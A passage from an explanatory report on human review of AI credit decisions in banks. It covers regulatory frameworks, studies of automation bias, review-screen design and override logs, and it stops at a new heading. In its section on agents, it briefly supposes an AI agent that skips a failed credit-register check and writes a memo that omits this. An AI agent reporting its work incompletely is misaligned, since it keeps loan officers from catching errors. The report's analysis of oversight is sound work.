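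OCC examiners are to check whether human review is effective, not just whether someone formally approved the output. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "human-in-the-loop" means a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or carries it out, while "human-on-the-loop" means someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene actively monitors the system. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or halt an action, and a high volume of approvals can undermine the review.

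Capacity is the easiest of these to check. An officer who approves 60 files in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. Even a skilled officer cannot read a 60-page file in that time, but her training records and job description would not show the problem.

The framework also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. In the version that Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces, the top tier, "critical", includes real-time credit decisions. The second tier, "high", includes AI-assisted underwriting and the handling of money-laundering alerts. The third tier, "moderate", includes summarising internal documents for credit memos, and human review is mandatory in this tier.

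The moderate rating therefore depends partly on the review. If staff approve the summaries without reading them, the bank has put the tool in too low a tier and may have given it weaker controls than it needs. The OCC seems to recognise this problem. Crowell & Moring advise that where a risk assessment relies on human review, the bank should ensure the reviewer's role is more than "a nominal click", a phrase from the framework.

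Like the April guidance, the framework is not binding. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and examiners cannot issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice demanding a correction, just because a bank departs from it. Under standards in force since 2 November 2026, they can issue one only for an actual breach of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. An examiner who finds officers approving everything in seconds could raise the concern informally, but would have to establish one of those grounds to issue a notice.

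Binding law does apply to the credit decisions themselves. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant the specific main reasons. If the lender uses both a score and an officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage at which the application failed. An officer who refuses an applicant after a good score must therefore know and record her own reasons, and cannot send a standard list of the model's negative factors. The OCC's tiers also depend partly on whether a bank can trace an AI's output to reasons good enough to give a refused applicant, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

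State-chartered banks answer to other supervisors. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework in September 2026, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Steptoe also warns that merely designating a reviewer may not be meaningful oversight.

### The United Kingdom: accountable managers and customer outcomes

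The UK relies mainly on rules that do not mention AI. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, a named senior manager is responsible for each main part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Most other staff, including loan officers, must follow conduct rules that require due skill, care and diligence, a standard an officer can't meet simply by agreeing with the AI.

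The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This focus on outcomes is closer than most rules to what the field studies measured. If an AI recommends unsuitable products and advisers approve them, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can look at what happened to the customers, whatever is in the approval records.

On 5 February 2026, new provisions on automated decisions replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. They generally allow firms to make significant decisions about people solely by automated means, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. In judging this, the firm must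 consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which includes credit scoring.

If an officer's review is only nominal, EU and UK law treat the decision as automated, and the bank may owe the applicant safeguards that it never provided.

The FCA published its most recent statement on the subject, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. The document sets out good practice and areas for improvement. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the FCA to clarify by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The document creates no new expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), but a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable.

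National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA wants meaningful human oversight rather than box-ticking. Its examples of poor practice include firms that deployed AI before setting up governance, which left staff with no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. A reviewer who notices the same error in ten files can correct those files, but the tool will keep making the error unless someone is responsible for acting on her report.

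The FCA also wants firms' incident reporting to cover near-misses as well as significant AI failures, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A wrong recommendation that a reviewer caught could be a near-miss, and a record of such cases would be some of the best evidence that the review works. However, staff may report fewer of them if a long list makes their department look bad.

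### Singapore and India

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would cover all financial institutions and give them 12 months to comply after the final version is issued. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They would match their controls, including human oversight, to that rating. Breaking the Authority's guidelines is not an offence, but the Authority can take a firm's compliance into account when assessing the firm's risk.

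Rating reliance is useful, but a firm could easily underrate it by looking only at a tool's formal role. A tool that only recommends credit limits has nearly as much influence as one that sets them if officers accept 98% of the recommendations without opening the accounts.

A committee appointed by India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, published proposals for responsible AI in August 2025. The proposals bind banks only if the Reserve Bank turns them into rules. One of the committee's seven principles is that AI should support human decisions but defer to human judgement. The committee also recommended that supervisors be lenient about a first error if the firm had proper safeguards in place. This could make firms more willing to report mistakes, but it would not protect the reviewer who made one unless her employer was also lenient.

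### The regimes compared

| Regime | Binding? | Whom it covers, and from when | What it asks of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and support, with awareness of automation bias |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Firms making significant automated decisions about people, since May 2018 | Real influence on the decision, or human intervention on request |
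| US model risk guidance | No | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, since April 2026 | Clear roles and responsibilities, but not for generative or agentic AI |
| OCC examiner framework | No | Examiners of national banks, since November 2026 | Expertise, information, capacity and authority to refuse |
| US Regulation B | Yes | Lenders, already in force | Specific reasons from the stage that led to the refusal |
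| UK senior managers regime | Yes | Banks since 2016, most other firms since 2019 | Reasonable steps by the responsible manager |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes | Firms serving retail customers, since July 2023 | Good outcomes for customers |
| UK automated-decision rules | Yes | Firms making significant decisions about people, since February 2026 | Meaningful involvement, or human intervention on request |
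| FCA good practice | No | Regulated UK firms, since October 2026 | Meaningful oversight and clear escalation routes |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | No | All financial institutions, 12 months after the final version | Oversight matched to the risk of each use |
| Indian committee's proposals | No | Published August 2025 | Deference to human judgement |
| Financial Stability Board | No | All types of financial institution, final version October 2026 | Ability, authority and incentive to intervene |

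When these regulators name a bias in the reviewer, they name automation bias. The term appears in the AI Act, the Financial Stability Board's draft and the UK data-protection regulator's guidance on AI. Neither Article 14 nor the Board's practice on human oversight mentions anchoring, confirmation bias, availability bias or loss aversion. Law firms' summaries of the OCC's framework and the FCA's examples do not mention them either.

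Automation bias means only over-reliance, so rules that name no other bias may lead firms to neglect under-reliance. The UK's data-protection regulator is an exception because its guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute, also warns about "automation-distrust bias", which leads people to dismiss a system's useful output.

A law that listed biases in more detail might not help much. A bank's records rarely show which bias caused an error, so an examiner would struggle to prove that an officer's error came from anchoring. It would be more practical for regulators to ask how often reviewers make each kind of error and leave firms to find out why.

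### The case for proportionate rules

Financial firms generally want regulators to set principles and let firms decide how much review each use of AI needs. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) took this position in its response to the Financial Stability Board's draft, asking for proportionate, non-prescriptive practices. Its members would bear the cost of stricter rules, so it has a stake in the outcome. But there is a good argument that reviewing every AI output can make the reviews worse.

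Suppose a team has 100 hours a month to review 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 are wrong. If it reviews all of them, it can spend six minutes on each and might catch 30% of the errors. If it reviews only the 200 riskiest, it can spend half an hour on each and might catch 80% of the errors among them:

| | Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | 15 |
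| Review the riskiest, chosen well | 200 | 30 | 24 |
| Review the riskiest, chosen no better than at random | 200 | 10 | 8 |

Selective review does better if the 200 outputs contain at least 19 of the 50 errors. A firm that can't predict where its AI fails has little reason to expect its selection to include that many, and errors in the outputs it doesn't review will reach customers. The case for proportionality is therefore strongest for tools with a long record of checked results, and weaker for a new language model whose error patterns are not yet known.

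Regulators largely accept that the amount of oversight should depend on the risk, and the OCC, the FCA and the Financial Stability Board all take this approach. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA's view is that existing rules already provide a foundation for responsible use of AI, and that firms cannot hand responsibility to an algorithm or its vendor. This flexibility leaves firms uncertain about how much review they need. Regulators use the words "meaningful" and "proportionate" throughout their documents, but a bank still has to guess whether seven minutes per file is enough.

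### The case against relying on a required reviewer

Critics argue that a legal requirement for human review can make things worse by giving false assurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that the requirement can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. He proposed requiring an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

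The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) how, when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. A loan officer who has seven minutes to review each file is in this position, and her signature protects the bank and the tool's developer more than the borrower.

Some evidence from finance supports the critics. Reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not prevent discrimination. Customers of the German savings bank trusted advice more when they knew a banker was involved, although the bankers had not made it measurably more accurate. A legally required reviewer could therefore reassure customers without making them any safer.

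Other evidence is more favorable to human review. Suppliers who could adjust an AI's credit limits had fewer late payments. The reduction was mainly among little-known private customers, about whom the suppliers probably had information that the model lacked. This suggests that human review is worth requiring where reviewers have extra information. Green's main objection would remain, however, because a law that requires review everywhere also applies where reviewers have no such information.

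Regulators have moved partway toward Green's second condition. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board asks firms to assess whether their overseers are effective, and the OCC's framework includes evidence that controls continue to work. But none of these regimes sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or requires firms to publish the share their reviewers catch.

Part of the disagreement is about what human review is for. Green's argument is strongest if the purpose of review is to catch errors before they do harm. The right to human intervention in EU and UK law also gives people a hearing, which may be worth having even if it rarely changes the result. A hearing may also improve the review, because an applicant can explain that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake, giving the reviewer new information and a specific error to look for. But appeals come from people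 the bank has refused, and a borrower who gets a loan too large to repay has no reason to complain until the payments fall due.

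## Designing the review step

Regulators let firms decide most details of a review, such as which files go to a person, what the screen shows first and what the reviewer must do before approving. Making it harder to accept the AI's advice usually reduces over-reliance, but it can also lead reviewers to reject more good advice.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 files. In 40 of them the AI is wrong and her first answer is right, and in 200 the AI is right and her first answer is wrong. A new screen makes her 10 percentage points less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong and 5 points less likely to follow it when it is right, so it prevents 4 errors and causes 10. The bank should still want the screen if following a wrong recommendation costs more than 2.5 times as much as rejecting a right one.

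### Which cases need a person

A reviewer adds the most when she knows something the AI doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

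Where the law allows it, a bank could divide its files in the same way. The AI might renew small credit lines for long-standing customers, while officers handle businesses whose prospects are hard to judge without talking to the owner. This gives officers more time for difficult files, but it can also contribute to availability bias. If the AI is wrong on 20 of the 100 files it refers to an officer and on 18 of the 900 it handles alone, she sees a 20% error rate, although the rate across all 1,000 files is 3.8%. She may then distrust the AI on simple files. She may also take a referral as a sign that something is wrong and look for a reason to decline.

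Adding a random, unmarked sample of routine files to her queue would help with both problems. It would also give the bank a chance to find errors the AI made with high confidence.

### First judgements and forced pauses

In judgement-first review, the officer records her own answer before the AI's appears. This guards against anchoring, because she reads the furniture maker's accounts without the AI's figure of £60,000 in mind.

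The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people decided which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A bank that adopts such a design should expect complaints and may see little improvement among the staff who need it most.

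Later tests are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Recording an answer first may therefore replace anchoring on the AI with confirmation bias toward one's own answer.

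The closest evidence from lending comes from *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), an experiment in which 149 American loan specialists approved or declined real past applications whose outcomes the researchers knew. For a random 10% of applications, the specialists saw the AI's signal before the application. For a separate random 10%, they skipped the initial estimate of the borrower's chance of repaying and gave only a final one. Neither change systematically affected their decisions or final estimates. However, the specialists spent well under a minute on a typical file and had only about six facts to read, so order could matter more when staff review a full set of accounts.

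A forced pause is cheaper to build than judgement-first review, but it helps only if the officer uses the time to review the file rather than, say, read email. In Rastogi and colleagues' student-prediction experiment, extra time alone hardly improved decisions when the AI was wrong. For an officer who handles 60 files a day, a 30-second delay on each also takes half an hour.

A bank could ask the officer to record a range, such as £35,000 to £45,000, or just the two or three facts on which the limit depends, instead of a full first judgement. She would have less to defend than if she had committed to one figure. If she recorded a sales figure and it differed from the AI's, she would know which line in the accounts to check.

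### Explanations that help with one error and hide another

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, tested four ways of explaining a credit decision. Their 8,860 participants were UK consumers, not bank staff. Each imagined being the applicant in five credit-card applications and decided whether to accept or challenge the outcome. Two outcomes were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

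- The algorithm used a debt-collection record that the applicant did not have.
- It refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of one fact, a debt-collection account.
- It ignored a relevant fact, an income of £280,000.

The simplest explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but did not show which items had mattered. The others showed only the items the algorithm had used and how each affected the decision.

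| Explanation | Spotted wrong data | Spotted over-reliance on one fact | Spotted an ignored fact | Felt confident about challenging errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Facts the algorithm used | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Those facts, with averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Explaining the algorithm's reasoning made people slightly better at spotting wrong data but much worse at spotting faulty reasoning. It also made them more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that a shorter list makes a wrong entry easier to see, while a stated rule leads people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether the rule makes sense. The experiment did not test either idea directly.

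The screens reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) make the second idea plausible. For one applicant, whom the algorithm had rightly refused, the list of facts used had a single row, showing four debt-collection accounts. The full list also showed an income of £21,117 and a credit card almost at its limit. Someone who reads only the short list has little to weigh against the algorithm's reason.

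Loan officers might be better than consumers at judging whether a rule is sensible. The test was also one-sided, because every error was a refusal and participants were imagining that they wanted the card. An outcome counted as wrong only because it conflicted with the researchers' simplified model of missed payments. Some lenders would consider it correct to refuse a high earner with a recent debt-collection account.

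For the furniture maker, the results support showing the sales figure beside the bank-statement entries it came from, and listing important facts that the tool did not use. Reasons that contradict the recommendation should also be prominent. In Wang and colleagues' loan experiment, disclosing reasons improved overrides mainly when the reasons conflicted with the recommendation, and Lu told ASU News that lenders should highlight signals that help staff notice such mismatches.

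Reviewers who need an explanation may not open it if it is behind a button. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people played lending officers. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had played a part. They avoided the explanation most when their bonus depended on repayment.

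### Confidence figures and yes-or-no signals

A confidence figure can be accurate on average and still mislead an officer who disagrees with the AI. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of the files it marks "80% confident", and the officer agrees with it on two-thirds of them. It could be right on 95% of the files where they agree and only 50% of those where they don't. When they disagree, the 80% on the screen then overstates the officer's reason to defer to the AI. A bank that records officers' first judgements can calculate and tell them how often the AI was right when officers disagreed with it at that score.

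Showing reviewers less of the AI's output can also improve their decisions. The specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study judged ten applications under each of five conditions. They made the right decision 68% of the time without the AI and 70% when they saw its estimate as a percentage. When they saw only whether the estimate was above or below 50%, they were right 74% of the time and took about 7% less time than with the percentage. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time.

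A vaguer signal might help when a specialist wrongly treats her own reading as independent of the AI's estimate. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, and her own reading is 2 to 1 against. If repayment and default were equally likely to begin with, she multiplies odds of 1.22 by 0.5 and gets 0.61, or a 38% chance of repayment, so she declines. If she instead sees only "above 50%", and knows that applicants in that group repay 80% of the time, she multiplies odds of 4 by 0.5 and gets 2, or a 67% chance, so she approves. Approving is the right decision here because the specialists' own readings in this experiment added nothing to the AI's estimate.

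In a bank, the officer may have heard by phone that the business has lost its main contract. A coarser signal would then make her more likely to follow a recommendation she had good reason to reject. Coarser signals correct under-reliance, but they could do harm where the problem is over-reliance. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that another team found no benefit from them in a fact-checking task. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026), a theoretical paper, shows that biased reasoning is hardest to correct this way in decisions where information is most valuable.

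The cut-off also matters. When it was 30% or 70%, specialists were no more accurate with the yes-or-no signal than with the percentage. The right cut-off is the chance of repayment at which someone relying only on the AI would switch from declining to approving. The experiment paid the same for each kind of correct decision, so the right cut-off was 50%. For a loan that earns £10,000 if repaid and loses £60,000 on default, it would be 86%.

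Specialists differed a good deal in how they used the signals, and Dreyfuss and Hoong predict a further gain of 2.5 percentage points from giving each person the cut-off that suits them best. They registered a trial to test this, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025). They planned to study the decisions of 200 to 300 loan staff, then give half of them personalised signals. The registry entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results.

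### What the reviewer has to write

Most systems let a reviewer accept a recommendation with a click but require her to explain an override. *Bias in the Loop*, the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, found that requiring extra work to correct a figure made people intervene less. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They accepted more wrong figures than the others did, but they also changed fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after controlling for participants' characteristics.

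The kind of error made a much bigger difference. People caught 82% of misprints and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the rules for counting emissions to spot. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, so the wrong ones do not seem to have made them hesitate. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of people made no difference, though it may have been too small or too hard to win.

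A loan officer would probably notice a figure of £600,000 that should be £60,000. An insurance payout recorded as sales is more like the errors that people missed, because the number does appear in the accounts and only someone who knows what counts as sales would spot the mistake. Checking the review screen more carefully does little to make up for not knowing this.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether an output is right and another correct the rejected ones. In a bank, an officer could then reject a limit without having to work out a new one, but a second person would have to read the file. A simpler option is to require staff to give a one-sentence reason when they accept an output as well as when they override it, although they can paste in a stock phrase or have a chatbot write it.

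A more useful sentence would give a reason why the decision might be wrong. Asking for that reason is a consider-the-opposite prompt, meant to counter confirmation bias and the kind of anchoring in which a number brings supporting facts to mind. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. The price influenced the experts less if they first had to give reasons against it.

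The review question should not favour a higher or lower limit. "What in this file could make your limit wrong?" is neutral, whereas "Why might £60,000 be too high?" will push officers towards a lower limit even when the AI's figure is already too low. One or two reasons should be enough, and asking for too many can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome was inevitable. People who had to think of many ways things could have gone differently found it hard and showed more of the bias, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

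### A second AI that argues against the first

A second AI can supply objections when officers won't think of them. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that having a language model argue against an AI's recommendation could help groups rely on that recommendation more appropriately, without adding much to their perceived workload.

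A second opinion can also make people doubt good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that always showing one alongside the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether it came from another person or another model. Letting people choose when to ask a peer for a second opinion sometimes avoided the increase in under-reliance. But an officer who already agrees with the AI has little reason to ask for one.

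If the first tool is right on 95% of approve-or-decline files, a second AI that must always disagree will argue for the wrong answer on 950 files out of 1,000, and a language model can make a weak case sound convincing. It would be safer to let the second AI object only when it can point to evidence, such as a bank-statement entry labelled "insurance settlement". It should also work from the original documents, because if it relies on the first tool's extract, it will repeat any mistakes in that extract.

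### Adjustment within limits

Some designs aim to make staff more willing to use a good tool. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between their own forecasts of students' test scores and a statistical model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three-quarters did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. The group allowed to adjust forecast more accurately overall because more of them used the model. In a second study, people were nearly as willing to use the model when the limit was 2 percentiles as when it was 10, so they seem to care more about having some control than about how much they have.

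Limits also cap the damage from a bad override, but they prevent staff from fully correcting large AI errors. If an officer can change the AI's £60,000 figure for the furniture maker by at most 10%, she cannot go below £54,000, even if she sees that the tool has miscounted the sales. If the customer is a sole trader, such a tight limit might also leave the officer without real authority over the decision, and EU or UK law might then treat the decision as automated.

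The limit should therefore apply to differences of judgement, not errors of fact. An officer who finds a wrong input should be able to correct it and run the tool again. Costello and colleagues' trade creditors had more freedom than Dietvorst's participants, and their results improved mainly on customers about whom the model probably had little information. This is an argument for wider limits on such files.

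### When to show no recommendation

The bank can also withhold the AI's recommendation on some files, so that the officer sees the accounts and any facts the tool has extracted, but no suggested limit or decision. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of officers who fear overruling a tool, it is better to withhold the recommendation when the AI is unsure, because even a weak recommendation would sway them.

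Dreyfuss and Hoong's results suggest otherwise. Showing a yes-or-no signal instead of the percentage helped most when the AI's estimate was between 34% and 66%, the range in which a bank following the model would show officers nothing. The results are compatible with the model because the loan specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so even a weak recommendation was better than their own judgement. Withholding the AI's output makes sense where officers working alone do better than the AI on the files it is uncertain about, and a bank can check this on closed cases before it removes anything.

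Withholding the recommendation may also help staff maintain their skills. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina helped people make nutritional choices. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better choices but learned nothing, even when they had made their own choice first. Those who saw only the explanation made better choices and also learned. The equivalent for an officer would be to see a note that a quarter of the year's receipts came in one payment, but no suggested limit.

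If officers learn that the AI withholds its recommendation on borderline applicants, they may treat a missing recommendation as a warning and decline. The bank could make a missing recommendation less informative by also withholding it on a few random files where the AI is confident.

### Two screens for the furniture maker

Suppose the tool sets limits at 15% of annual sales. It has read sales of £400,000 from the furniture maker's accounts, which gives a limit of £60,000. But £130,000 of the £400,000 was the insurance payout, so sales were £270,000 and the limit should be £40,500.

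| | Recommendation first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Opening view | "Recommended limit: £60,000. Confidence: high" | Accounts and bank statements |
| First task | None | Enter regular annual sales and a range for the limit |
| Explanation | Strong sales, no missed payments | Her sales figure beside the tool's, with the entries behind each |
| To accept | One click | One sentence on what could make the limit wrong |
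| To change | A written justification | The same sentence |

On the first screen, the officer sees £60,000 before she knows anything about the business. The explanation gives two favourable facts, and both look true. The confidence label is based on how well the model usually predicts repayment and does not reflect the misread payment. To act on any doubts, she has to write a justification.

On the second screen, she goes through the bank statements, leaves out the payout, and enters £270,000 and a range of £35,000 to £45,000. The tool then shows its £400,000 next to her figure, and she traces the £130,000 difference directly to one entry. She corrects the entry, and the tool recalculates the limit as £40,500.

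The second screen depends on her noticing the payout. If she also counts it as sales, the two figures match and she may feel surer of a wrong limit than she would have on the first screen, so she should have to write the sentence even when she and the tool agree. The second screen also takes four extra minutes a file, which would add four hours a day for an officer with 60 files. Using it for only 12 of them, chosen for their size or because the tool is new to that kind of business, would add 48 minutes. None of the experiments compared two complete screens like these by testing them on working loan officers.

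### One approval for many steps

An AI agent might collect the furniture maker's documents, extract the figures, classify the income, check the credit register, calculate the limit, write the credit memo and prepare the offer, then ask the officer for a single approval. If the work has 12 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, about 11% of files will contain at least one error.

The errors also become harder to see. Once the agent has classified the payout as sales, the same £400,000 appears in the calculation, the memo and the offer letter. An officer can't catch the error by comparing the three documents, because they share a source. She may also miss a skipped step. If the credit register was unavailable and the agent carried on, the memo might not include this.

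Rejecting the package is harder than rejecting a score, because it may mean discarding a finished memo and disappointing a customer who expects an offer that afternoon. Beck and colleagues found that people objected less when they had to type even a single number, so an officer who has to restart the whole process will probably let more errors through. Objecting would be easier if the agent could return to the income classification, correct it and redo only the later steps.

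Asking an officer to approve every step would leave her too little time for each one. With 60 files a day and 12 approvals per file, she would have 35 seconds for each approval in a seven-hour day. With two approvals per file, she would have three and a half minutes for each. The first should come after the agent has extracted and classified the figures, but before it calculates a limit that could anchor her judgment. The second should come just before the first action that the bank can't easily undo, such as sending the offer. At that point she needs a list of what the agent did, what it tried and failed to do, and what will happen when she approves, with links to the original documents.

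A reviewer's approval should cover only what she saw. If the AI agent later receives a new bank statement and raises the limit to £65,000, it should have to ask for approval again.

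## Override rules, staff incentives and tests of the review

Even with a well-designed screen, a loan officer may approve a doubtful credit limit if the rules make it hard to change, or if her bonus depends on how many files she clears. A bank therefore has to decide who may overrule the AI, avoid paying staff to approve files quickly, and test whether its reviewers catch errors.

### Who may overrule the tool

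Lenders had to decide who could overrule a model long before they used AI. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for American national banks, covered scorecards, which rate applicants against a cut-off score. A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one who scored above it. The OCC withdrew the bulletin in April 2026 along with its other older guidance on models, but lenders still use both names. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), an article for bank compliance staff, applies them to loan terms as well. By that definition, the officer who cut the furniture maker's limit from £60,000 to £52,000 made a high-side override.

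The 1997 bulletin set separate rates for high-side and low-side overrides, each divided by the number of applicants on that side of the cut-off. Suppose 600 applicants score above 210, 100 score between 190 and 210, and 300 score below 190. Officers decline 30 of the top 600, a high-side rate of 5%, and approve 24 of the bottom 300, a low-side rate of 8%. Some banks sent the middle group to an analyst and left it out of the count. The OCC objected and wanted them to use the upper score as the cut-off. If analysts approved 60 of the middle 100, those approvals would then count as low-side overrides, and the low-side rate would be 84 out of 400, or 21%. A bank whose AI marks some files "refer to officer" can likewise understate its overrides by leaving those files out of the count.

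The bulletin also sorted overrides by reason: a bank policy for certain applicants, information the model lacks, or intuition. FICO, which sells credit scores, recommends in *Model Management Best Practices* giving every override a reason code and avoiding vague codes such as "miscellaneous". A bank whose AI reads documents also needs a code for wrong inputs, because these are faults to fix rather than differences of judgement.

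For the furniture maker's bank, the rules might look like this:

| Situation | Loan officer | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| The tool used a wrong input | Corrects it and runs the tool again | Finds out why the tool went wrong |
| Limit within 15% of the tool's | Decides alone and gives a reason code | Reads a random 5% of files |
| Limit more than 15% higher or lower | Proposes a limit | Decides before the customer hears |
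| Approval or refusal against the recommendation | Proposes a decision | Decides before the customer hears |

The second person should read the file before seeing the officer's proposal, which could otherwise become another anchor. Requiring a second signature only for low-side overrides would make refusing a good borrower the easier choice. The random 5% should include files on which the officer accepted the tool's limit, so that officers cannot avoid scrutiny by accepting it.

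Written rules also help a bank treat customers alike. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that inconsistent overrides for similar applicants can amount to unlawful discrimination. If officers approve a man who scored five points below the cut-off because he "seemed reliable", the bank will struggle to explain why they refused a woman with the same score.

Some banks cap the number of overrides. In 1999, the trade website BankersOnline reported hearing that examiners looked for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores, though the examination procedures contained no such rule. Under a strict cap, if the AI began misreading a new type of bank statement, an officer who had used up her overrides by mid-month would have to accept the errors that followed. A safer policy is to investigate when overrides reach the cap.

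Override rules vary among the lenders that researchers have studied. Many suppliers on the Credit2B platform needed a manager's approval to depart from its recommended credit limits. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) describes a looser system at an American credit union. Its guidelines recommend refusing applicants with a credit score below 620 or a debt-to-income ratio above 45%, but loan officers can override them at their discretion. The credit union expects officers to justify their decisions with what they know about the borrower.

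### A small override log

To judge whether overrides are good decisions, a bank needs to know how the loans turned out. Suppose a lender breaks even when 8% of its loans default, and has followed 300 low-side overrides for two years:

| Reason for approving | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Rate the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: long-standing customer | 100 | 11 | 11% | 12% |
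| Information: officer confirmed a new contract | 120 | 5 | 4% | 12% |
| Intuition | 80 | 11 | 14% | 12% |
| *No override: score just above the cut-off* | *1,000* | *70* | *7%* | *7%* |

The overrides had a combined default rate of 9%, so a manager who looked only at the total might ban them all. That would lose the 120 loans based on confirmed contracts, which did better than the loans just above the cut-off. If the model's 12% default estimate were right for the borrowers with confirmed contracts, the chance of five or fewer defaults would be under 1%.

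Long-standing customers defaulted about as often as the model predicted, so their loyalty gave officers little reason to expect better repayment than the model did. The bank might still lend to them to keep their other business, but it should account for what that costs. The overrides based on intuition lost money. However, there were 11 defaults against an expected 9.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the log is not enough to conclude that officers' hunches were worse than the model. The 1997 bulletin advised banks to phase out overrides that they had not shown to be effective.

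Officers choose the reason codes for their overrides themselves, and may record a hunch as "information" if that code attracts fewer questions. The firm should check a sample of the overrides coded this way for supporting evidence, such as a contract or phone note.

The log can also mislead whoever updates the model. FDIC (2024), a credit-card examination manual with text from 2007, warns that overrides can seriously compromise later checks of a model. In this example, a new model trained on the 120 good loans might rate low scorers as safe, because its training data omit the contracts that made these borrowers safe.

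### Applicants who never got a loan

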